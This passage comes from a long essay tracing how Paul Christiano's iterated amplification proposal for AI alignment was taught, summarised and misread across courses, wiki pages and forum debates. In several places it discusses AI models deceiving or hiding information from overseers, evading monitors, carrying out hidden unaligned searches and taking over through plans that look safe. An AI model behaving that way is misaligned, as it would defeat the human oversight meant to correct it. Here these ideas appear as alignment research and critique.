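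The second limit is on the size of the implicit tree of questions. Beth Barnes had described a similar problem in debate, called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 1,000 steps that all look equally sound, but one is wrong. A critic who challenges a step at random has a one in 1,000 chance of picking the bad one. The judge may suspect that something is wrong, but neither debater can show where. Christiano still thought the trees could be arbitrarily large compared with the overseer, but he now believed that the models' capability limited the size of the trees, a limit that does not apply to the count of 2^n − 1 simulated people.

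He had discussed some of these issues before 2018. It wasn't clear then whether they would require a fundamental change to the algorithm or only some adjustments.

They led him to imitative generalisation, the subject of the 2021 article. In this method, developers search for written hypotheses that people find plausible and that help them predict cases whose answers are already known. People then use the hypotheses to judge new cases, and a model learns to copy their judgements. In the tram example, the hypotheses might describe how far passengers will walk in the rain. The overseer would then have the network's knowledge in a form that a person could read and question.

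Christiano regarded this as "pretty contiguous" with iterated amplification. It rests on very similar assumptions, and HCH limits what it can achieve in basically the same way. It also didn't cover every case, so he and his colleagues were now looking for the hardest ones. He preferred to call both methods "training strategies" rather than paradigms. Each was meant to align systems that researchers had not known how to align before. He saw the paradigm as his way of working, in which he looked for any possible case where a strategy fails and then designed a better one.

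He contrasted this with recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate results and those evaluations train the next model. As he described it, people judge actions in hindsight. A model could recommend a tram route on a hunch that nobody can verify, and earn its reward later if the trams fill up. The model can therefore be smarter, but a group of weaker agents must keep a stronger one in check. Developers could also check plans in advance for obvious dangers, so the method would fail only if the stronger agent could take over using a plan that didn't look dangerous. Christiano thought such failures might occur only long after AI had changed the world, but he wasn't comfortable relying on that in his own research. He called this a methodological choice, and said most people cared more about whether an algorithm works in practice.

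The newcomer was therefore half right. Christiano had stopped developing the scheme but kept its aim and most of its assumptions. Readers could not have learned this from the posts in the sequence, because the explanation appears only in a comment.

### Christiano's later work

Christiano had left OpenAI by the end of April 2021, when he answered readers' questions on LessWrong in *AMA* (2021). He said he left largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment. He thought there was about an even chance of finding a method for aligning powerful systems that, at least in theory, looked in every way like it would work. People around him were far more doubtful but encouraged him to try. He also mentioned a big gap between the ideas he had written up and the ideas he wanted to write up.

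The search for hard cases became "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", the first major report from Christiano's new organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report is about getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer, which is close to the informed oversight problem that the sequence left out. He later worked on heuristic estimators, which are meant to estimate a quantity from incomplete arguments and revise the estimate given new ones. The *'AI safety' tag* page on gwern.net lists a 2024 paper on them by Christiano and colleagues. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute.

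### The syllabus

While Christiano was moving to ARC, iterated amplification became standard course material. The student group EA Cambridge ran an online course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, with a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo. When Ngo announced the early 2022 round in *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), the latest cohort had about 150 participants in groups of four to six. The undated *Technical AI Safety Reading List* preserves an earlier version of the curriculum. Ngo's late-2022 syllabus is archived as *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*. Later pages come from BlueDot Impact, the organisation that grew out of the Cambridge course, and include *Unit 4* of its AI Alignment course and *Unit 2* of a newer one. MAIA, a student group at MIT, covers iterated amplification in *Week 5* of its summer 2026 course.

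| Course | Week or unit | Main readings on amplification | Optional readings on amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early reading list | 6 | "Humans Consulting HCH"; parts of an overview of 11 alignment proposals | Cotra's summary; the 2018 OpenAI paper |
| Early 2022 | 5 | OpenAI's work on summarising books; Ought on factored cognition; the 2018 OpenAI paper | Not in the announcement |
| Late 2022 | 5 | The same three, with a blog post in place of the book paper | "Humans Consulting HCH"; "Strong HCH"; Cotra's summary |
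| BlueDot, AI Alignment | 4 | BlueDot's own introduction; the 2018 OpenAI paper | Factored cognition; the book work; Robert Miles's video |
| BlueDot, newer course | 2 | BlueDot's own introduction | None |
| MAIA, summer 2026 | 5 | BlueDot's introduction | "Humans Consulting HCH"; the 2018 OpenAI paper; Miles's video |

None of these versions makes Cotra's summary a main reading, although it was the best-known short account. By late 2022 it was the last item under further reading, where Ngo recommended it for the comparison with AlphaGo, and BlueDot's unit doesn't list it. The OpenAI paper stayed on the reading lists much longer. Most students who took these courses would therefore have learned about the proposal as a way to produce a training signal, the version that Shah had warned was incomplete.

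The earliest reading list may have given the fullest picture of the safety problem. It assigned proposals from researcher Evan Hubinger's overview of 11, including one that combines amplification by imitation with adversarial training, in which an overseer looks for situations that would make the model misbehave. Later versions replaced this with texts about splitting tasks, and in late 2022 neither that week's readings nor its exercises mentioned corrigibility.

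The course also taught amplification in the same week as debate. In early 2022, Ngo estimated 120 minutes of reading, with 105 for the readings on splitting tasks and 15 for the one on debate. By the end of the year, the figures were 60 and 50. Participants also spent part of the session playing a debate game from OpenAI. Amplification had no comparable activity; the closest was an exercise from week 3, in which students asked a language model how it would achieve some large goal, then how it would carry out each step, and continued until the answers stopped making sense.

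Ngo's questions were often more precise than his descriptions. In one, he notes that amplification can use imitation, supervised learning or reinforcement learning, and asks how the results would differ. Wei Dai had to put this distinction on a list of confusions. In another, Ngo quotes Christiano's definition of alignment and asks whether "what the human wants" means what people say, what they think, or what they would think after much longer reflection. The notes for the preceding week explain Cotra's trade-off between capability and alignment. A student who worked through all of this would learn more about the proposal than from the assigned texts alone.

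In the announcement for early 2022, Ngo treats recursive reward modelling as an example of a broader class called iterated amplification. Christiano would probably have disputed this, since he had told the newcomer that recursive reward modelling belonged to a different research paradigm. Ngo's late-2022 version omits this classification, though it still uses "iterated amplification" as the name of a class, with the book-summarising work as an example. It also lists "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", described as ARC's research agenda, as further reading for the following week, on interpretability. The listing doesn't connect it with amplification, so students could easily miss that Christiano had moved on to this problem because of the limits of the scheme they studied in week 5.

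The course seems to have given the subject the most time in early 2023, when task decomposition and debate each had a week. Mitchell Reynolds, a paid facilitator, wrote up that round in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (Reynolds, 2023). He took his definition of iterated amplification almost word for word from LessWrong and had ChatGPT summarize the week's papers. ChatGPT's paragraph on amplification mostly rearranges the abstract of the OpenAI paper. It describes building a training signal from easier subproblems without an external reward function, but doesn't mention a human overseer or alignment.

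### BlueDot's introduction

*Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks?*, an introduction BlueDot Impact wrote in early 2024, covers task decomposition, recursive reward modelling, debate and two other approaches. It is now the account new students are most likely to read, because both of BlueDot's courses and MAIA assign it. TAISI, a student group in Toronto, has also copied the AI Alignment curriculum almost unchanged.

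BlueDot's example is an AI that summarises a book. A person would have to read the whole book to check its summary, so the AI summarises each page, then each chapter from the page summaries, then the book from the chapter summaries. People can check each stage quickly. BlueDot calls this iterated amplification, and says that "iterated amplification and distillation" also trains the model on the whole book paired with the final summary. Christiano uses both names for the same proposal. Under BlueDot's definitions, a system that only splits tasks and never trains a successor counts as iterated amplification.

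BlueDot instead covers the idea of helping a person judge an AI's work under recursive reward modelling, using the example of an assistant that helps an ordinary editor apply Wikipedia's 50,000 words of style rules. In Christiano's proposal, splitting the task is one way to give the overseer this help. Students who learn the two as separate techniques may not see why anyone thought splitting tasks would keep an AI aligned.

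BlueDot says that OpenAI proposed iterated amplification in 2018. The paper came out that year, but Christiano had already been publishing the idea on his blog for years. BlueDot also says, more misleadingly, that researchers abandoned task decomposition because factored cognition "does not seem to hold for all tasks". It is more careful in a footnote, where it says that it is fairly confident but not certain that little such safety research continues, and that it can't see what companies do in private.

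Christiano gave the newcomer different reasons: the overseer may not be able to access some of a model's knowledge, and the models' ability limits the size of the tree. Both are related to the difficulty of splitting tasks, but neither is a finding that tasks can't be split. BlueDot's version also makes the work look like a dead end, whereas Christiano thought his next method continued it.

Weak-to-strong generalisation, which *Unit 4* covers alongside the OpenAI paper, shows how far the field had moved. In BlueDot's example, researchers train GPT-2 to answer true-or-false questions and use its often mistaken answers to train a much stronger model. The stronger model ends up more accurate than GPT-2, probably because it had already learned many of the answers. Christiano wanted the overseer always to be at least as capable as the model, whereas researchers in these experiments assume it will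 be weaker and measure what happens.

MAIA's week goes further, moving from scalable oversight to AI control, the study of how to prevent a catastrophe even if the model is actively working against its developers. Amplification depends on copies of the current model being trustworthy enough to help oversee the next one, which control research doesn't assume. The OpenAI paper and Miles's video are still listed, but among some thirty further readings, and MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) assigns no work outside the weekly meetings. BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and its page for *Technical AI Safety* lists scalable oversight among several topics. Participants in that course learn about iterated amplification mainly from a few paragraphs in the introduction.

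### Cotra retold through Gato

A participant in the Cambridge course commented under Gabe M's 2022 post on Gato that the post covered what week 5 was "all about". The post combines Cotra's summary with a paper on Gato, a DeepMind model that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gabe M warned readers that this was a first post by someone fairly new to alignment.

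In the main example, a novelist has a fast but mediocre AI friend. The novelist asks for a character description or the end of a scene, usually several times, and keeps the best answer. Training the friend on the questions and the chosen answers makes it better, so the next book goes faster. After a few years, the friend can write a great novel from one line.

The story is easy to follow and shows why a slow process can train a fast model. But the novelist can always recognise a good scene, so the story leaves out the problem Christiano was trying to solve. It also mostly shows choosing among attempts instead of splitting a task. The course participant asked whether 20 physicists given the problems of the day would have come up with relativity. Gabe M answered that 20 scientists are more likely than one to include someone with the right insight, and 1,000 more likely still.

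If each proposal had a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 2 per cent with 20 proposals and about 63 per cent with 1,000. Someone would still have to pick out the right theory. Dai's worry about a judge with a blind spot also applies, since the danger grows with the number of proposals.

Gabe M concludes that the method "practically works" for making superhuman AI but is "only theoretical" as an alignment plan. The second claim is right, because Cotra had required that both steps preserve alignment, and nobody had shown how to guarantee that.

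The first half overstates the case for Christiano's proposal. Gabe M's main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the fixed rules of Go. In their paper's abstract, Christiano and colleagues describe iterated amplification as closely related to this kind of training, "except that it uses no external reward function", and they report results only in algorithmic environments. AlphaGo Zero's success therefore doesn't show that the loop works when the standard for a good answer has to come from how a person splits questions.

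The other evidence is OpenAI's book summariser, which Gabe M calls a version of the method. It split up a task that people couldn't easily judge. But according to the summary in Reynolds's notes, the finished model still summarised small sections and then summarised those summaries. It had not learned to summarise a whole book in one step, so it lacked the distillation that Gabe M's account depends on.

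Gato fits the scheme less well. It learned to imitate many specialist AIs, which Gabe M reasonably calls distillation, and matched them on about a third of its tasks. But Gato hadn't helped produce those specialists, and the next generation would not come from a team of Gatos. Gabe M suggests that amplification could come from more training or from a larger model, since Gato had 1.2 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. But amplification in Christiano's sense leaves the model unchanged, and counting any increase in size as amplification would make every larger language model an instance of the scheme.

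### The reference pages

Two similar short definitions differ in whether each new AI must be aligned. LessWrong's tag page, which Ben Pace last edited in July 2020, describes developers starting with weak aligned AIs and using each one to build "a slightly smarter and still aligned AI". In October 2024, *What is Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA)?* on AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, opened with nearly the same sentence, but described each new AI as teaching "a slightly smarter AI". The page still calls this an alignment approach, but its opening definition would fit almost any AI that helps to train another. Neither definition mentions a team of copies, so neither explains what amplification is.

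The longer explanation on AISafety.info departs further from Christiano's. It replaces Hugh with groups of experts, so that the AI won't inherit one person's values or biases. The experts train a "tier-1 agent", which is better than all of them because it combines their expertise. Copies of this agent then train a tier-2 agent, and so on.

This reverses the roles of the two steps. In the OpenAI experiments, the trained model was always less accurate than the team it learned from, and the team's advantage came from combining several calls to the model. If distillation alone produced a student better than its teachers, developers could repeat it and would hardly need amplification. The human also leaves after the first tier, much earlier than in Christiano's account. The page gives no reason for its claim that each tier remains aligned.

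Its section on the experiments is much better. It reports the doubled computation and the saving in supervision, both of which Shah left out, and says that nobody knows whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. A reader would understand the evidence but misunderstand the method. AISafety.info's broader page, *What is scalable oversight?*, comes closer to Christiano's motivation when it describes the basic idea as using AI systems to help supervise others.

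### Two later meanings of "amplification"

BlueDot's introduction says that running a model for longer or prompting it to reason in steps can also amplify it. It calls amplification with tools "scaffolding" and gives the example of Devin, an AI system that writes software by breaking up the work and using a code editor and a browser. Ngo had already listed a paper on "least-to-most prompting" as an example of amplifying a model beyond its normal ability. In that method, a model splits a problem into simpler ones and solves them in order. According to the summary in Reynolds's notes, the method raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on SCAN, a test of following unfamiliar combinations of commands, from 16.2 to 99.7 per cent. This is good evidence that splitting a problem can help a model, but the method involves no overseer and doesn't train a new model on the result.

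The AI 2027 scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, restores the training step and uses Christiano's name for the whole loop. A fictional company amplifies a model by letting it think for longer or running many copies, then trains a new model to reach the same results with less compute. This loop is one of the breakthroughs that lead to a superhuman programmer. The scenario amplifies the model alone, while Cotra's formula amplifies a human and a model together. Someone who learned the term from the scenario would take it for a way to make AI more powerful, and might be surprised that Christiano proposed it to keep people in control.

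The other meaning, which keeps the overseer, appears in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper assigned in BlueDot's newer course. Rohin Shah, the first author, and his co-authors use "amplified oversight" for supervision that comes as close as possible to that of a person who understood all of an AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect on it. This is very close to what Christiano wanted from informed oversight and HCH. Amplified oversight doesn't require a tree of subquestions or training a series of models, and the paper discusses debate more than any other method.

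## What readers understood and misunderstood

Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who learned about iterated amplification from these explanations. The closest thing is a questionnaire that 34 people answered before the Alignment Forum opened, but it asked what they wanted to read. The other evidence is forum comments, reviews and readers' accounts of their own confusion. All of it comes from people who cared enough to write, most of them regular LessWrong users. Most were also judging their own understanding, which is a poor test because someone with a coherent misreading doesn't feel confused. Nguyen's draft is a rare exception because Christiano checked part of it.

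The questions listed on LessWrong's tag page give a rough idea of what remained unclear. In February 2020, JanB asked whether iterated amplification tackles the inner alignment problem. That May, Issa Rice, an unusually careful reader, asked how it exceeds human abilities, although Cotra had presented this as the scheme's whole purpose two years earlier. In August 2021, Chantiel asked whether it is really more powerful than imitation. People also ask questions to challenge an idea, so these don't prove that anyone had misread it.

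A commenter under *List of resolved confusions about IDA* used to think that the AI would be "basically human-level" after the first distillation, but had since learned that it would be better than people at some things and worse at others. The misunderstanding probably came from Cotra's example, which assumes a nearly human-level first model. Christiano had told Slepnev that the scheme didn't need one.

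### Vaniver's two accounts

Vaniver, a LessWrong user, left the fullest record of a reader changing his mind. He wrote *My confusions with Paul's agenda* in April 2018, after Christiano offered his prize for problems with the approach. The part Vaniver thought he understood best was approval-directed agents. If he asked one to buy him a plane ticket to Austin, every part of it would do what he would approve of, including the part that decided how much computing power to use. It would not send angry tweets to the airline to try to get a discount. But he doubted that anyone could divide up human judgement like this, because the right small decision often depends on distant considerations. He thought an agent that consulted a full human conscience at every step would be too slow to compete, and one that used rough approximations would make predictable mistakes.

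He had similar doubts about iterated amplification. As he understood it, developers repeatedly take small steps that they know are good, and by induction they reach a result that is far from where they started but also good. He didn't think they could know that a step was good in the way that mattered. An early assistant might learn from its overseer's ratings to hide distressing information, and every later model could inherit that behavior.

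He also expected a partly corrigible agent to build a less corrigible successor, whereas Christiano expected a more corrigible one. In his view, an agent that passed 90 per cent of alignment tests was probably not aligned and could be more dangerous than one known to be incorrigible. He pointed out that the tests people know how to write are likely to be the ones they know how to pass.

Vaniver (2019) wrote that he had been confused about how Christiano's argument for alignment worked. He still considered his objections correct, but only as objections "to the thing I was hallucinating Paul meant". In 2018 he had believed that Christiano wanted to chain small aligned pieces into a large aligned whole. He now thought one hope was to give each piece an incentive to be honest. Each piece would receive a question in English, use all its computation to answer it, and exchange only messages the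 operator could read. A separate hope was that small pieces would be cheap, since ten minutes of a personal assistant's time costs a few dollars.

Vaniver's second account corrected a real error. In replies that MIRI published a month after Vaniver's first post, Christiano denied arguing that a system is aligned because its parts are. But Christiano's case depends on more than honest pieces, and the second account doesn't mention training against rare failures. Vaniver's first reading was also less mistaken than he made it sound. Christiano did argue by induction, and in a later exchange with Jan Leike he still said he hoped amplification would preserve alignment. Vaniver had misunderstood why each step was supposed to work.

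His remaining doubts were more specific:

- Honest pieces might together carry out a search that develops aims of its own. A commenter asked how this could happen unless some piece higher up started it. The reply was that one probably would, for example by having the pieces below it search for better ways of searching.
- Short written messages may not carry enough information. People who design a car keep revising each part as they learn about the others, which is difficult if helpers can't talk to one another.
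- The system has no independent standard for judging how it splits questions. People can find out how many golf balls fit in a Boeing 737, but it is much harder to find out which way of thinking gives the best estimates. A system that assesses its own methods may simply approve of them.

### What Leike's team had in mind

Specialists also had trouble understanding the agenda. In 2018, someone asked Leike, who worked on recursive reward modelling at DeepMind, how that work related to Christiano's agenda. He answered that he was "not entirely sure" and that other people seemed to struggle with the agenda as well. He found Cotra's summary and the OpenAI paper the clearest texts, but wasn't sure how they fitted into the whole.

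While Leike's team was developing recursive reward modelling, they thought amplification was a method in which a model copies an expert's reasoning. After they consulted Christiano and Stuhlmüller, their paper ended up calling that method "imitating expert reasoning". By the time Leike wrote his comment, he now took amplification to be a broad framework for training with a human in the loop, one that included debate, factored cognition, recursive reward modelling and AlphaGo. It wasn't obvious to him what it excluded.

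Christiano agreed that iterated amplification was very general. It covered any training that alternated between making an agent more capable and using a strong expert to train an efficient agent. Recursive reward modelling fitted this description, though debate didn't seem to at first sight. He said the human wasn't essential, and he thought developers might well start from a simple "core" of corrigible reasoning instead. This supports Zhu's advice to picture a corrigible assistant in the boxes of HCH.

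Both of Leike's readings therefore had some basis. The narrow one matches Cotra's example and the OpenAI experiments, which rely on imitation, and the broad one is close to Christiano's definition. Christiano's reply also supports the classification in Ngo's course announcement for early 2022, which treated recursive reward modelling as a kind of iterated amplification. But Christiano had put the two in different paradigms when he answered the newcomer in 2021, so his comments support either classification.

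He told Leike that he had meant the concept as a tool for analysis and hadn't been trying to claim other people's ideas. He admitted that it had probably been naive to expect to keep the two apart without much more care.

### Testimony from the 2018 Review

LessWrong holds an annual review in which users nominate, discuss and vote on posts that are at least a year old. In the review of posts from 2018, the user evhub nominated Zhu's FAQ, writing that it was the first time he felt he understood Christiano's agenda "in its entirety", having previously understood only "bits and pieces". He thought the FAQ was a major factor in why he eventually came to work on the agenda. The following year's announcement, *The LessWrong 2019 Review* (2020), reprints his comment as an example of a good nomination.

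The user was Evan Hubinger, who later wrote the overview of 11 alignment proposals that appeared on an early course reading list. A copy of his CV on Longterm Wiki lists the username and his theoretical safety research with Christiano, but only Hubinger could say what led him to that research.

His testimony is good evidence that the FAQ helped the readers Zhu wrote it for, people who already knew parts of the proposal but couldn't connect them, but it is little evidence about newcomers. People also nominate posts they value, and only users with more than 1,000 karma, the site's measure of reputation, could take part that year. Another comment under *Paul's research agenda FAQ* called it one of the "big, public, steps" in clarifying what Christiano meant, and voters placed it among the top ten of 20 posts about AI.

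A reviewer of Yudkowsky's critique wrote that it was perhaps the first real conversation they had seen about Christiano's work between two people who deeply disagreed. The reviewer had also learned a lot from Yudkowsky's comments under the FAQ.

### A reviewer from outside

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, was the closest to an ordinary outside reader. Habryka had offered him *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, a printed selection of LessWrong posts from 2018 in five small volumes, to review. When Gasarch announced his review in *Review of A Blog Book based on the Less Wrong Blog* (2021), he said he wasn't sure who had compiled the collection.

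Gasarch thought the collection bogged down in its essays on iterated amplification, which took up about a third of the alignment volume. In his first draft, he guessed that the technique required an AI to explain its actions at regular intervals so that it couldn't game the system. He wanted to know whether Christiano had tried this and what had happened.

A commenter replied that this wasn't the core idea, which nobody could try yet because AI wasn't smart enough. The commenter said that GPT-3 didn't seem to know why it did things, and that training it to explain itself might work only because it was too stupid to lie convincingly. The commenter compared researchers to someone in medieval Europe who has a dragon's egg and can practise on lizards and horses, but has no dragon to train.

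Gasarch then asked the commenter to describe the core ideas, and promised to use the answer. The commenter was presumably Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the AI 2027 scenario, since Gasarch thanks him in the published review for his comments on the subject. The commenter described the usual loop, in which developers amplify an aligned system M into Amp(M) and distil that into M+, which is smarter than M but not as smart as Amp(M).

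The commenter thought alignment shouldn't be too hard to preserve during amplification, because thinking for longer shouldn't make an aligned agent stop being aligned. They also thought distillation should be possible, because Amp(M) can oversee the training of M+, which isn't smart enough to fool it.

This answer is a good short account of the loop, and it gives a clear reason for having the stronger system oversee the weaker one. But it makes alignment sound too easy. An example in Zhu's FAQ shows why well-meaning copies may not be enough. One group of agents, asked to increase YouTube's revenue, decides to increase the number of views. A second group, which doesn't know the purpose, does this by counting every view three times. The answer also leaves out the problem of informed oversight.

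Gasarch's first guess was closer to the safety check that this answer leaves out. Zhu's overseer keeps the model honest by making it explain its actions and auditing some of the explanations. Gasarch had mistaken that check for the whole proposal, and the answer covered only the loop. Zhu had already described this as a common misconception.

The published version simplified the answer further. In *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory*, Gasarch (2022) defines an aligned system as one that "gives the right answers for the right reasons". This is stricter than intent alignment, which allows honest mistakes. He omits that M+ is weaker than Amp(M), although the commenter's case for safe distillation depends on it. He also tells readers that "you always make sure" the system is aligned, without saying how.

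He accepted that current AI wasn't smart enough to try the idea, which was only partly true. OpenAI had run the loop on five kinds of puzzle in 2018, and those results would have partly answered his original question. They did not test whether a model would deceive its overseer, which was the commenter's main concern. Gasarch ended by asking how long people should debate an approach before they can try it. He thought such a debate was worthwhile if it produced interesting results, as research on quantum computing had, but he saw none here. He rated five of the ten alignment essays "meh", more than in any other volume.

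### Which argument the critics answered

Some expert critics worked directly from Christiano's own posts. Vanessa Kosoy won the top prize for reviews in the 2018 Review for criticising "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'". Christiano had separated an AI's motivation from its competence, and she argued that separating the problem of definition from the problem of optimisation was more useful.

In the critique MIRI published, Yudkowsky cited Christiano's ALBA scheme and Cotra's summary as descriptions of the approach, and also drew on long conversations with Christiano. He warned that he might be criticising his own "potentially straw misunderstanding". The commenter under Wei Dai's list who asked for the main argument for safety thought Yudkowsky had indeed picked the wrong argument, human imitation instead of worst-case training.

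The original thread partly supports this. Yudkowsky wrote that he was most interested in the idea that exact imitation of humans could avoid the usual dangers of reinforcement learning. He illustrated the danger with an AI that writes a program for solving Rubik's cubes. People can easily test whether the program solves them, but they would find it much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would write only what that person would write, so the problem wouldn't arise.

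Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve this problem, but said it was "not how my approach hopes to get around" it. He was relying on both informed oversight and worst-case training, so the commenter had identified only half of his answer.

The commenter's summary is also a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who suspected that Christiano didn't want perfect imitation and asked how quickly safety would decline as the copies got worse. He would have been fairly reassured by a copy identical to Christiano except for an IQ five points lower. But he thought a copy that could merely pass for human in conversation might have any harmful property that people couldn't detect.

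Part of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned a method that Christiano had suggested in an earlier conversation but had since become pessimistic about. The method was to train a large collection of predictors and compare them where they disagreed, to expose any that were dishonest. Assuming a million predictors, Yudkowsky estimated that exposing the bad ones might take 14 million samples, each requiring a person to think for a day, and that the method would slow the system down a millionfold. Christiano agreed that such a slowdown was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold one "almost totally doomed". But he had mentioned the method only as one possible way to make a system reliable, and by then he preferred other approaches.

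Christiano concluded that the difficulties were legitimate and that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, "though not his account of my current beliefs". Yudkowsky had misidentified some of Christiano's reasoning but still found real obstacles. Yudkowsky's objection to groups whose members don't understand what the group is doing applies regardless of how the models are trained. Christiano granted that if aligned agents together carried out unaligned optimisation, "we're back to square one".

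Yudkowsky objected again under Zhu's FAQ, this time focusing less on imitation. He expected models trained on human examples to have "weird squiggles", meaning that they would behave as intended on most inputs but go wrong on some that looked normal. He also compared a corrigible superintelligence to one that believes 51 is prime, when it is 3 times 17. Such a mind might be possible, but almost everything else it learned would count against the belief.

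Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that he wanted a model that never failed in a way people couldn't recover from, even if it didn't match their intentions in every detail. This looser requirement would let developers keep the model well away from anything dangerous. He said Yudkowsky didn't seem to be "engaging with this basic hope", and guessed that he hadn't understood it. The FAQ had brought the argument closer to Christiano's actual position, but it hadn't settled what that position was.

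Some of the disagreement was mainly about whether the proposal would work, not how well anyone had explained it. Yudkowsky didn't believe that a complicated recursive scheme would work on the first try, with only about six months to stabilise it. Christiano answered that developers could experiment in advance on smaller systems, where failures would not be catastrophic. He estimated a more than one in three chance that alignment methods would keep working as AI grew, without much extra effort, and thought Yudkowsky was more than 90 per cent confident that they wouldn't.

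The commenter who had found a gap in Christiano's induction also asked how the worst-case argument worked. Christiano explained that developers would repeatedly ask the amplified team to find an input on which the new model behaves badly. If the team performed badly 10 per cent of the time, a tenth of the searches would fail, but that wouldn't mean the model could fail on a tenth of its inputs. After several exchanges, the commenter wrote, "I think I'm finally starting to understand your thinking here."

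The commenter then pointed out that the kind of mathematical guarantee Christiano had in mind limits only the total number of mistakes. If the limit still allowed 1,000 more, the next 1,000 searches could all fail. Christiano agreed, and said that developers would then have to run the search 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training. This helps only if the team can find such inputs. Christiano had written earlier in the thread that if it can't, and there is no other way to train a model that is certain to be harmless, "we are just screwed anyway".
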